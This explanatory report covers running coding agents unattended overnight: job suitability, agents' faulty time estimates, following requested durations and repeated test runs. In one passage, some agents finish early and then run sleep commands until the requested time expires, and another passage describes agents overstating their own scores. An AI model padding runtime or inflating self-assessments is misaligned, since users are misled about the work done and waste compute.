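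The next question is whether a program could tell a correct result from a wrong one. If not, the agent can still produce something to read in the morning, such as a draft or a list of suspected faults, but it shouldn't produce anything you plan to use unread.

A job is also better suited to a long run if it divides into pieces that can each pass or fail separately. When an eight-hour job is split into eight one-hour pieces, checking each piece before starting the next stops a mistake in the second from spoiling the remaining six. Saving a version after each piece also means that a failure loses one hour of work instead of eight. Without the checks, the constant-hazard formula gives the eight pieces exactly the same joint chance of success as the undivided job.

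Finally, the choice should depend on whether the agent could do something you can't undo. Version control can restore code, but it can't recall an email or a payment. Time horizons are a poor guide to this risk because, according to METR, mistakes are penalized in very few of its tasks. If the job touches anything irreversible, the agent should work on a copy and have no access to the original.

Two hypothetical jobs show how the answers combine. In the first, a team wants to port a date-handling library from Python to Rust. The library has 40 modules, each of which would take a person about three hours to port, and a complete test suite of 6,000 cases. Each case is stored as an input and an expected output, so the same cases can test the Rust version.

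As a single task, the port would take a person 120 hours. By Ord's formula, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have about a 0.5% chance of completing it. But the team can test each module separately. If the agent gets 80% of the modules right, 32 of the 40 pass and the team can see which eight failed. Nobody uses the new version yet, so the team can throw away anything that goes wrong.

This is a good job to leave running. The team should have the agent start with the modules that others depend on and save its work after each one that passes. The team should also hold back a few hundred cases for the morning. A person should look at the eight failures before the agent retries them, because METR's repeated runs suggest that many would fail again.

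In the second job, a company wants to redesign its billing system, which has no tests. A person would need about 60 hours, half as long as for the port. Some of the billing rules exist only in the old code, and others are known only to the accounts staff. The agent could write its own tests, but if it misunderstands how to charge for a cancelled month, its code and its tests will probably contain the same error. The parts of the system are hard to separate because they share database tables. If the new system sends 5,000 wrong invoices, the company can't undo that by restoring the old code.

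The company shouldn't leave an agent to do the redesign overnight, but it could have the agent build the missing check. The agent would work on a copy of the system that can't send email and write a program that recalculates last year's invoices with the old code and stores the results. The company can verify these results by comparing them with the invoices customers received. The accounts staff then decide which rules should change. The stored results serve as a test suite for any part of the redesign that shouldn't change the amounts, and the company can consider giving that part to an agent on a later night.

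## How well agents estimate time before and after the work

If the team porting its date-handling library asks the agent whether it can finish by morning, the agent will estimate the time in minutes. Once the work is done, it will also say how long the work took. Either answer can be badly wrong, because the model has no internal clock.

### Why a language model has no clock

A model can tell from the order of the text it reads that one command came before another, but not whether two seconds or two hours passed between them. Monperrus points out in *coding agents sense of time* that a two-minute restart and a two-hour scan are each a single tool call.

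The model can't observe its own speed either. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through a provider's service with network delays, and 20 seconds on a home graphics card, even though the words are the same each time. Speed also depends on how many other requests the server is handling.

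An agent can still learn a lot about time from its training and its tools. The table extends a shorter list by Garikaparthi to cover coding agents.

| Information | Does the agent have it? |
|---|---|
| How long a task usually takes people | Yes, roughly, from training data |
| The current time | If the harness adds it to the prompt or the agent runs a clock command |
| How long a finished command took | If the output or a log includes it |
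| How long the user took to reply | If the messages carry timestamps |
| How long the next test run will take | Only as a guess from earlier runs |
| Its own generation speed | Only by comparing clock readings |
| How long its current response has taken so far | No, until it next reads a clock |

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that models can roughly estimate elapsed time by converting a count of tokens into clock time. They found support for this when they asked models to judge how long dialogues had lasted. Models could also shorten their answers for users in a hurry without losing accuracy.

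Estimating elapsed time from token count fails when an agent waits for slow commands. A 25-minute test run may add only three lines to the transcript. At the 80 tokens per second that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 25 minutes of generation would add about 120,000 tokens.

### Estimates without any clock

Garikaparthi tested four models on 68 tasks, ranging from a "hello world" program to a summary of a legal document. Most took 1 to 90 seconds. Before each task, the model estimated how long it would take. The median estimate was 6.1 times the true time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models underestimated, with median estimates of 55% of the true time for OLMo3-7B and 78% for Qwen3-8B.

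GPT-5's estimates did tend to rise with the true duration (a correlation of 0.55). They also became more accurate when Garikaparthi raised the model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it reasons before answering. At the highest setting, the median estimate was 3.8 times too long. He attributes the improvement to the extra reasoning, which slowed the work and so brought its duration closer to estimates that were already too long.

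When models compared random pairs of tasks, they nearly always identified which one took longer, but many of those pairs were easy because one task took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi then chose 26 harder pairs, including 11 in which the task that looked more difficult was quicker. For instance, writing FizzBuzz took 4.7 seconds, while a seemingly simpler question about swapping two variables took 20.3 seconds. GPT-5 was right on only 2 of those 11 pairs, which suggests that it was judging time by apparent difficulty.

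The evidence for that is weak. A model guessing at random would do this badly about 3% of the time, but Garikaparthi tested four models, and the chance that at least one of four random guessers would do this badly is about one in eight. The other three models scored close to 50% on the same pairs. Some pairs were also nearly tied, such as one with times of 9.4 and 10.1 seconds, so even a model that estimates its own speed well could easily choose wrongly.

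The models were no better at estimating time after the work. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. In another test, with six small agent jobs such as building a web page or refactoring old code, it underestimated instead. Four of the jobs ran for between 609 and 616 seconds, but it estimated about 30 seconds for two of them and less for the other two. All four appear to have failed, so they probably got stuck and reached a time limit. A stuck program adds very little text to the transcript, which may be why the estimates were so low.

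These results show how poorly a model can judge time when it has almost no information. The question after each task included a description of the task and the model's response, but no timestamps. Both OpenAI models are also old, and few people would leave an agent unattended on a 20-second task. It would take a different experiment to find out whether the same errors occur in a long session full of logs.

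Telling a model how far off its estimate was may make its later estimates somewhat more accurate. After Garikaparthi told GPT-5 its error on one task, it overestimated by an average factor of 2.3 on five new tasks, compared with 13.2 on five earlier ones. He cautions that the two sets of tasks were different, so the feedback may not explain all of the improvement. Individual estimates were still wrong by factors of two to four.

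### Timestamps that models don't use

An agent can have the time in its prompt and still fail to act on it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests this with TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios. In each conversation, an agent looks something up with a tool and the user later asks about it. The agent can answer from the earlier result or call the tool again. A stock price may be out of date within seconds, while a patent record should still be accurate a week later.

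The researchers gave each conversation three different delays before the last question. In fast-changing scenarios, the delays averaged three seconds, three minutes and three hours. At least five people judged whether the agent should repeat the tool call, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. A model's score is the average of two rates: how often it repeats the call when people wanted it to, and how often it answers directly when they didn't. A model that always or never repeats the call therefore scores 50%.

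The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Most models reacted to the timestamps by calling tools more often in general, including when people thought the old answer was fine. They also repeated calls more often in conversations with more messages, even when the delays were similar, so they may have been judging the information's age by the number of messages.

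Difficulty subtracting timestamps explains little of this. Scores rose by at most four percentage points when the researchers wrote the elapsed time into the prompt, as in "2 minutes passed". The Qwen3 models had the timestamps but mentioned them in their written reasoning less than 4% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then tried to fix the problem. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt, with example rules for when to repeat a call, substantially improved OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most of the others. Further training worked much better. They trained five small open models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses from 50 scenarios, and all five improved greatly on the other 26. Monperrus concludes from this study that only training fixes the problem, which overlooks the gains from prompting for o3 and o4-mini.

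TicToc's scenarios are mostly about services such as bookings and live prices, and none of the models is recent, so the 65% is not a good estimate of how a current coding agent would do. But the same mistake could be serious in an unattended run. If an agent relies on a three-hour-old test result after other agents have changed the code, it may build on something that no longer works.

### Forecasting whole jobs

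AgentTime, which Ofengenden and Andriushchenko published in October 2026, tests newer models on much longer work. Its 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks and include exam questions, office work on a computer, software projects and AI research. The main experiments use three agents: Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The researchers removed the benchmarks' time limits and ran a timer outside the container where the agent worked. The agents could check the time but couldn't see or change the official record.

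In the forecasting experiment, each agent read a task and answered the question "How long will it take you to complete this task", in minutes. A separate session then did the task with no deadline. The typical miss in the table is the average factor by which the forecast was above or below the actual runtime.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Forecasts that were too long | Average overestimate | Typical miss |
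|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3 times | 3.8 times |

Fable's median forecasts are close to the actual times, but its individual forecasts are poor. Some are too long and others too short, so the errors nearly cancel in the average. A user could improve Sol's forecasts by dividing them by three, but dividing Fable's by 1.3 would leave most of the error. Some of the error is unavoidable because the same agent can take a different route through the same task each time. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take (the planning fallacy), while these agents usually overestimate.

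The agents had the same median forecast, 15 minutes, but they gave longer forecasts for longer tasks. When one task took ten times as long as another, the forecast was on average about 8 times as long for Fable and Sol, and 13 times as long for Astra.

Earlier models did much worse on a narrower set of tasks. A preliminary study used ProgramBench, where each task is to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both estimated about an hour and a half for most tasks, regardless of the program. Opus 4.8 seemed accurate because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, and its estimates were about four times too long. As with GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, the slower agent's estimates looked better even though it was no better at predicting its own speed.

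The newer models may be better at this, but the wider range of tasks probably also helps. An exam question and a research project are easier to rank by time than two programs that both need rebuilding. Garikaparthi's random and hard pairs differed in the same way.

Studying the job first didn't make Opus 5's or Sol's time forecasts more accurate. The researchers gave the models the ProgramBench instructions alone, then the documentation as well, and finally a sandbox where they could try things out. Sol's forecasts grew longer as it learned more.

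The agents lack information about how they will work. An earlier write-up, *your agents are not time aware*, reports that agents spent more than 80% of the clock time on ProgramBench thinking and generating text, at a speed they can't observe. Sol also made the same forecasts in Claude Code as in Codex, although it needed about 2.5 times as many round trips in Claude Code.

### Human weeks and agent minutes

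People often complain that coding agents estimate time as if a person were doing the work. Monperrus relays a developer's report that Claude estimated three to four weeks for a chatbot feature that took one day. He thinks the cause is training data full of project plans and blog posts that reflect how long the work took people.

AgentTime only partly supports this explanation. In about 4,100 short sessions, it asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates for a human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person. So the models do distinguish their own time from a person's when the question specifies whose time to estimate.

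A request to "plan this feature" doesn't specify whether to estimate the agent's time or a human team's, and most of the plans a model has read were for human teams. Asking how many minutes the work will take the agent itself is more likely to produce a usable number. In AgentTime, forecasts made in response to a similar question were too long by an average factor of 1.3 to 3, far less than the fortyfold errors Monperrus describes.

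Monperrus also argues that overestimates make agents stop too early. An agent may finish the first phase in four minutes, describe the second as one to two weeks of work, and ask whether to go on. If nobody is there to answer, it would sit idle all night. This seems plausible, but Monperrus does not measure how often it happens. To avoid it, the user can tell the agent beforehand to continue through all the phases without asking.

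No single correction factor for agents' time estimates works for every set of tasks. In the earlier write-up, Fable 5 overestimated the time for successful runs by an average factor of 3.1 and Sol by 9.9, much more than in the final study. Agents overestimated most on short tasks, and short exam questions made up about a third of the tasks in the earlier version but just under a quarter in the final one. A factor taken from quick fixes would probably be wrong for an overnight job.

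### Looking back at finished work

After finishing a task, an agent may have many clues in its session about how long the work took. To test how much agents rely on these clues, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used finished runs of 23 tasks and asked each agent how long its own run had taken. They asked under five conditions that progressively removed information, and collected two answers per task in each condition.

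| Condition | What the agent has to read | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A copy of the finished session | The usual ones, plus one that returns the elapsed time |
| Native | A copy of the finished session | The usual ones |
| Context-only | A copy of the finished session | None |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the log | None |
| Scrubbed | The same transcript without timestamps, other time cues or the model's encrypted reasoning | None |

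With the elapsed-time tool, the agents' answers were almost exact. Accuracy changed little across the next three conditions, even after the agents lost all their tools, because the text still contained the times. It dropped sharply when the time cues were scrubbed from the text. Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, while Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Fable's rose less because it was already off by a factor of about 1.4 when it could see the cues.

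Ten short science questions caused most of the error for Sol and Astra. Without them, estimates from scrubbed transcripts were off by a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. These figures rest on only 13 tasks, but they are more relevant to someone running a coding agent. A session with many commands shows roughly how much work took place even without timestamps, while the answer to a science question can be a few lines long. The unit may also matter, because the agents were asked for minutes, and rounding a 12-second answer up to one minute makes the estimate wrong by a factor of five.

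In 29 of its 46 answers on scrubbed transcripts, Astra declined to give a number until the researchers asked again for a best estimate. Fable did this 8 times and Sol never did. A user might prefer Astra's behaviour, since a missing estimate is less misleading than a confident one that is five times too long.

Scrubbing took away the model's reasoning along with the timestamps, so the experiment can't show exactly how much each contributed. But the timestamps were clearly useful to the agents. Every transcript that the researchers examined contained some evidence of time:

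- test reports with lines such as "Finished in 2.34s"
- dates in file listings, build logs and version histories
- the model's own earlier remarks, such as "this should take about ten minutes"

Many agents searched their own transcripts for clock readings. An agent can estimate how long it has been working by comparing the timestamps in an early file listing with those in a later one.

Recent agents can therefore tell how much time has passed if the evidence is in the session and they read it. This fits with Garikaparthi's results, since his models had no timestamps to read, and with TicToc, which shows that models can ignore timestamps they have. These findings don't show whether an agent will check the time on its own while it works, which matters when a user has told it how long to work.

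The agents may have little sense of time beyond such clues and the length of the transcript. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, their estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the true runtimes in Claude Code and 0.48 in Codex. Counting the visible events in the transcript did slightly better, at 0.91 and 0.52. The earlier write-up argues that agents track more than length, because their estimates still had a correlation of 0.4 with runtime after the researchers controlled for length. The later paper leaves the question open.

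In records from AI Village, a project in which several AI agents share a computer environment, agents estimated their working time accurately when timestamps were present, but their typical error more than doubled for pauses in which they had chosen to sit idle. They also tended to copy each other's estimates, including mistaken ones. After reading another agent's estimate, an agent usually gave a number within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in similar cases where it had not seen one. In one case, an agent claimed more than 80 minutes of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it. Agreement between agents is therefore weak evidence that their figure is right.

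### Getting a better estimate

An agent's forecast is accurate enough to tell a ten-minute job from an overnight one, but not to plan an evening around. Forecasts are typically off by a factor of about three, so a job forecast to take two hours could easily take anywhere from 40 minutes to six hours, and some jobs will fall outside that range.

Records of earlier work should be more reliable. Garikaparthi recommends logging how long each type of task takes and having external software track the time. Monperrus suggests adding the start time, end time and duration to every command's output, and putting the elapsed time into the prompt at every turn. He also recommends writing facts such as "boot takes about 2 minutes" in the project's instruction file, since an agent can't guess them. He doesn't test these measures, but AgentTime's results on estimates made after the work suggest that recent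 agents would make good use of the recorded times.

The team porting the date library could have the agent do five of the 40 modules in the afternoon and log the time for each. If these five average 14 minutes, the other 35 should take a little over eight hours, and an agent that starts at 22:00 should finish shortly after 6:00. This assumes the remaining modules are about as hard as the first five. The agent can check this assumption during the night by reading the log and updating the estimate after each module.

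## Whether an agent works for as long as it is told

Instead of asking how long the port will take, the team could tell the agent to work for eight hours. Whether the agent would do so depends mostly on the model. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call the ability to work for a requested time duration-following. They tested it by asking agents to work for a "full" period on each of the 222 AgentTime tasks.

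Each agent attempted each task three times in fresh sessions, and the requested time typically rose fourfold with each attempt, for example from 1.25 minutes to 5 and then 20. Across all tasks, the requests ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. The researchers wanted each agent to have too little time in some runs and too much in others. If an agent stopped early, they recorded the time and didn't restart the agent. A hidden cutoff, at twice the longest request for the task, ended 41 of the 1,991 runs.

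| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Early | Late | Deviation | Runtime when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 12.1 times longer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 5.0 times longer |
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 1.9 times longer |

The deviation is the typical factor by which a run was shorter or longer than requested. At Fable's 2.86, a run meant to last one hour would typically end after about 21 minutes or nearly three hours.

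The last column compares runs of the same task. The researchers assumed that runtime grows as the requested time raised to a power b, so an agent that follows requests perfectly has b = 1. They found b = 0.90 for Astra, 0.58 for Sol and 0.24 for Fable. This means that when Fable is asked to work 16 times as long, it runs about 1.9 times as long (16^0.24 ≈ 1.9). Comparing runs of different tasks would raise that figure to about five, because the longer requests went with harder tasks, which take longer anyway.

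Fable mostly takes as long as the task needs. When given the shortest requested time for each task, it exceeded that time in 79% of cases, and its median runtime was 1.8 times the request. When given the longest, it stopped early in 89% of cases, and its median runtime was 0.3 times the request.

Sol is better at long requests than the table suggests. It overran 91% of the shortest requests, which lowers all its figures, but it was on time for 64% of the longest. Most of Astra's misses were also small overruns on the shortest requests, and it was on time in at least 82% of runs on the two longer ones. Taking 90 seconds instead of 75 doesn't matter to someone planning a night's work.

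The evidence on overnight runs is limited, though. Agents were asked to work for more than 8.3 hours on only four of the 222 tasks, and each agent ran each task only once per requested time.

### Swapping the harnesses

Fable ran in Claude Code while Sol and Astra ran in Codex, so the harness might have caused Fable's poor results. But Sol and Astra differed widely even in the same harness, which already suggested that the model matters. To separate the effects of model and harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes. The table converts their results into the same measure as before.

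| Model | Harness | Within 5% of the request | Runtime when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 5% | 1.2 times longer |
| Fable 5.1 | Codex | 1% | 1.9 times longer |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Code | 27% | 8.7 times longer |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 61% | 12.8 times longer |

Replacing Fable with Astra makes the last figure about seven times larger in either harness, while replacing Claude Code with Codex makes it only about one and a half times larger. The choice of model therefore matters more than the choice of harness for a user who needs an agent to keep to a schedule.

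The harness still affected how Fable worked. On the exam questions, it wrote about 1.6 times as much text in Codex as in Claude Code but answered fewer correctly, 43 of 54 compared with 48.

The swap is weaker evidence of how precisely each harness lets a model keep time. The swapped runs went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, and Astra's steps in Claude Code took a median of 25 seconds. An agent asked to work for 75 seconds had to finish within 79 seconds to be on time, so one extra step could make it late. Using OpenRouter without changing the harness also lowered Fable's deviation on a set of questions from 3.78 to 2.95, about as much as changing the harness did.

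### A count that starts ten minutes late

An agent can badly overrun even when it has a clock. In one run in Codex, Fable was asked to work for 75 seconds on a chemistry question from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock. It said it was checking "so I can pace this against the 1.25-minute window you asked for", although that window had closed almost nine minutes earlier. It answered after 15 minutes, 12 times the requested time.

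Fable tended to do most of its thinking before it first checked the clock, then count the requested time from that check. On this question and another hard one, the first check came between 35 seconds and 10 minutes into the run in Claude Code, and between 4 and 11 minutes in Codex. An agent can't tell from the clock how long it has been working unless it also knows when it started.

Writing the start time into the instruction should fix this, though the researchers didn't test it. A ten-minute error would matter much less in a four-hour run, where it is only 4% of the time. The error also can't explain why Fable stopped early on long requests, since starting the count late should make a run longer.

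### Ending on time without working

An agent can reach the requested time without doing anything useful at the end. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks other than exam questions. They counted the agent as working if its result changed in the last fifth of the run or if a job it needed was still running.

Astra met this rule in 11 of the runs. In 24 others it was re-checking earlier work. In the remaining 14, it appeared to have finished and then ran a sleep command, which makes the computer wait, until the time was up. The researchers could classify 158 Astra runs in total, including exam questions and runs that missed the requested time. Astra ran a sleep command in 14 of these (9%) and re-checked earlier work in 74 (47%).

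Sol did the same in 3 of 13 on-time runs. All four of Fable's on-time runs met the rule for working, but four runs are too few to show that it behaves better. On one exam question, Fable had its answer after about 20 seconds and kept checking the clock until the 75 seconds had passed.

Re-checking may be worthwhile in a coding job, where a second run of the tests can reveal a fault. Sleeping uses few tokens, but it gives the user a false idea of how much work the job needed. If an agent finishes at midnight and sleeps until 6:00, it could have spent those six hours on another job. The instruction is part of the cause, because an agent told to work for a "full" period has no approved way to stop when the work is done.

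### What the extra time buys

The longest working time requested for each task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score was the same for nearly two thirds of the tasks. The score rose on 23 to 25% of tasks, depending on the agent. Astra worked about 12 times as long and improved its score on 23%.

Some of those improvements are probably luck. Astra's score stayed the same on 64% of tasks, so it must have fallen on about 13%. More time seldom makes an answer worse, so most of the falls probably come from variation between runs, which would produce a similar number of rises. On that assumption, the extra time helped on only about one task in ten.

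AgentTime's mix of tasks also makes extra time look less useful than it might be on a large software project. About half the tasks, including 52 exam questions, come from benchmarks that mark a result only as right or wrong. If an agent answers correctly in the first minute, another 19 minutes can't raise its score. Fable's scores are an especially weak test of extra time because its runtimes differed so little.

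Time made a large difference on some individual tasks. On one task from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

The requested time also affected how long Fable ran much more when the work had no natural end. When asked to work 16 times longer, Fable ran about 8.5 times longer on five benchmarks that involve building or improving something, including ProgramBench, but only about 1.6 times longer on the other 13. In one programming-contest task where a solution can always be improved, it ran for 3.6 minutes when asked for 10, 12 minutes when asked for 40, and 61 minutes when asked for 150, using only 30 to 40% of the requested time.

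Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, enforced a time limit instead of asking agents to work for a set time. They gave three coding agents 60, 300 or 600 seconds to repair test suites from real Java and Python projects. The researchers had removed the mocks (stand-ins for components such as a payment service), their prepared replies, and the checks on how the program uses them, and the agents had to supply what was missing. All three agents, including Claude Code, used the same model, DeepSeek-v4-pro.

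More time produced more tests that ran successfully, up to a point, but didn't make the new parts more faithful to the originals. In the main experiment, which had a 300-second limit, most failures came from agents running out of time. Nearly all the tests agents delivered ran without errors.

A test can run without checking what it should. In an example from Ning and colleagues, a payment request times out once and the bank approves the second attempt. A faulty program sends the bank a third request but still reports success. A test that checks only the final result misses this fault, but one that counts the requests catches it.

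An agent that looks only for a passing result has no reason to add the stricter check, even with ten more minutes. This may be why the extra time helped agents finish but didn't make their work more faithful. Ten minutes is much shorter than an overnight run, but a longer run could have the same problem.

When the time is fixed, the best model can also depend on how slow the tools are. Ma and colleagues had six sizes of the Qwen3 model play timed text adventure games. With no delay after each action, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion ones on one game at time limits of 50 to 120 seconds, because it made more moves. When each action took about 50 seconds, all the models made a similar number of moves and the largest scored best on every game. By the same logic, a stronger but slower model should suit a coding job where the agent spends most of the night waiting for tests.

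### A clock, a budget and a warning

A clock helps an agent only if the agent changes its plan after checking it. Every agent in AgentTime already had one. Ma and colleagues gave models a timer and three quarters of their usual time to solve mathematics and science problems. GPT-5.1 used the timer on only 8% of GPQA questions and finished 48% on time, while DeepSeek-V3.2 used it on every question and finished 43% on time.

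Showing an agent its remaining budget has a similar weakness. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent ten hours and 5 million tokens to classify millions of texts or extract information from them. Tools showed the agent how much time and how many tokens it had left, and the instructions said that the harness would end the run when either ran out.

None of the 60 runs reached ten hours, but 21 used up their tokens, eight of them without delivering the required file of answers. Four of those eight were Sol's. In one run, Sol wrote that it should monitor the budget, then started a script that sent thousands of texts to the model one after another, and the tokens ran out soon afterwards.

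An overnight agent can therefore run out of tokens long before it runs out of time. It should produce a usable result early and improve it afterwards, so that the user still has something if it reaches a limit. A larger budget sometimes helps. When Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without enforcing the limit, Opus 5's average score at detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But most runs still did worse than the same model when it judged each text separately, so poor budgeting was only part of the problem.

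Training can improve timekeeping. Ma and colleagues first trained models on examples of problems solved within set times, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts. For an attempt that takes time t out of an allowed time T, the reward is

- 0 if it is late
- a small fixed reward if it is on time but wrong
- the fixed reward, plus the reward for accuracy, plus λ × sin(πt/2T), if it is on time and correct

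The last term is a bonus for using the available time, and λ sets its size. A correct answer at half the allowed time earns 71% of the bonus, and one at nine tenths earns 99%. The bonus barely grows near the deadline, so the model gains little from using the final seconds and risking a late answer.

The trained 8-billion-parameter model finished 52% of GPQA questions on time, compared with 36% for Qwen3-8B. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it finished 53%, compared with 30%. The method clearly helps, but the model still missed the limit on nearly half of these problems. Its scores on machine-learning tasks also rose sharply, but its training data included 500,000 data-science examples, so better use of time may not be the main reason.

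The formula may also have a flaw for long runs, because it gives the bonus for elapsed time rather than for work done. An agent that solves the problem and then waits could get almost the full bonus. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that control over runtime may come from training that emphasises requested durations, but their experiments don't show how OpenAI trained Astra or whether a reward of this kind led it to sleep.

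An agent could instead warn the user when the budget won't be enough. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents in four environments to predict, at each step, the least and most budget they would still need, and to raise an alert if they were unlikely to finish. All five tended to be too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that would probably fail.

This is compatible with AgentTime, where agents usually expected tasks to take longer than they did, because an agent can overestimate both how long it will work and its chance of success. Stronger agents weren't reliably better at judging their budgets. The correlation between ability and budget judgment was about 0.35, so ability accounts for only about an eighth of the variation.

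Lin and colleagues found that training could improve this skill. Until it does, the user can set a rule in advance that works even if the agent is too optimistic, such as having it move on after a module fails its tests three times. The instruction should also say what the agent should do next, because an alert at 2 a.m. does little good if the user is asleep.

### Asking for a result instead of a duration

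The user could state only a goal, with no duration. AgentTime can't show whether this works better, because it used only one wording for its duration requests, and that wording already included a goal. With no requested duration, the three agents had median runtimes of 6 to 13 minutes on the same tasks, which suggests that a goal alone won't keep an agent working all night if it thinks it has finished.

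Agents are also poor judges of how well they have done. In preliminary work on ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their final scores by an average of 20 percentage points. Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for a program that passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, by more than 10 points. If the goal is "make the program work well", the agent decides when it has been met, but the harness can check a goal such as "all 6,000 cases pass".

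### Two ways to ask for four hours

Suppose the team wants the agent to work on the remaining 35 modules from 22:00 to 2:00. It could make much the same request as in AgentTime:

> Work on porting this library for a full four hours, and do the job as well as you can in that time.

Here, Astra would probably run for about four hours. Sol would have a fair chance of ending on time. Fable would stop after about 72 minutes if it followed its median for the longest requests, although porting a library resembles the open-ended work on which it responded better to the request.

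This wording leaves out what the agent should do if it runs out of work, what it should finish first, and what it should leave behind if a limit ends the run. It suits a job where the result can always be improved, such as making a program faster, if the agent can measure the improvement.

The second wording sets a checkable goal and uses the time as a limit:

> Port the modules in the order listed. A module is finished when all its test cases pass. Save your work after each one. You are starting at 22:00. Check the clock before each module and don't start a new one after 01:40. If a module still fails after three attempts, record the failure and go on to the next. Then run the full test suite and write a summary. If you finish early, stop and report the time.

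Nobody has compared this wording with the first, so the case for it rests on separate findings. Giving the start time addresses Fable's late count, and saving after each module protects against a run that delivers nothing. Permission to stop removes the agent's reason to sleep until the time is up. At 14 minutes a module, the agent would finish about 16 of the 35 before 1:40, so it shouldn't run out of work anyway.

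The second wording is better for the port because the team can count the finished modules in the morning, whatever time the agent stopped. It is still only a request, so if another job needs the machine at 2:00, the team should set a timer outside the agent to end the run.

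## Slow test suites and waiting for commands

An agent can keep to a four-hour limit and still spend most of it waiting for tests. In February 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that Claude "can't tell time" and, left alone, will spend hours running tests instead of making progress. He had 16 agents writing a C compiler and designed their tests around this weakness.

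### How one edit can take 200 minutes of testing

Suppose a project's full test suite takes 50 minutes, and the agent starts it with a command of about ten tokens. Unless the output includes the duration, the agent can't tell from it that 50 minutes have passed.

Some tests fail, and the log is so long that the harness shows the agent only part of it. The agent runs the suite again to find the missing error messages, edits a file, and runs the suite a third time to check the edit. Then the context window fills up and the harness clears the old tool outputs, including the third result, so the agent runs the suite a fourth time. It has now spent 200 minutes on tests for a single edit, and the second and fourth runs only reproduced the results of the first and third.

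Frequent testing is harmless when the tests are fast. In a transcript from *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), an agent ran a suite of 93 tests four times, and the number of failures fell from 16 to 3, then 1, then none. The last run took 0.39 seconds. Pytest, the program that ran the tests, prints that figure in its summary, so this agent could see how short the run was. With a 50-minute suite, the same four runs would have taken three hours and 20 minutes.

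Agents often test more than four times. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) reports an average of 8.8 test runs per task across 7,745 records of agents repairing programs, with a range from 2 to 19 depending on the agent and model. At 50 minutes each, 8.8 runs would take over seven hours, although many of these runs probably covered only a few tests. Many runs can also be a sign of trouble. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), agents ran their own test files more often on tasks they failed to solve than on those they solved.

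Tests also give an agent more to do. In *Building to the Test* (2026), Claude worked for about 17 to 27 minutes when it had no automatic checker for its program. With a checker, it worked for 65 to 221 minutes and used the checker 35 to 114 times. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing faults that Claude would otherwise have missed.

### Why agents repeat tests

The clearest waste is rerunning the same tests when the code hasn't changed. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1,200 attempts to fix bugs in Python projects, made by Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple open-source agent that works only through shell commands. Claude Code repeated tests without a new edit on half of the tasks, and one version of Mini-SWE-Agent did so on 83%.

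Transcripts from the study show agents trying to run the same test repeatedly. In one task, Claude Code tried eight times to run a Django test with the wrong command, getting the same error each time, before it found the project's own test program. In another, Mini-SWE-Agent ran one test eight times in nine steps, filtering the output differently because none of the filtered results showed what had gone wrong.

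The third agent already had a clear result. One test failed because it checked for behaviour that the agent was supposed to remove. The agent couldn't decide whether it was allowed to change the test, so it ran one group of tests 22 times and a single test 18 times, without making another edit, until it reached its step limit. If each run of that group had taken 25 minutes, like the suite in the example at the start of this report, the 22 runs would have taken more than nine hours.

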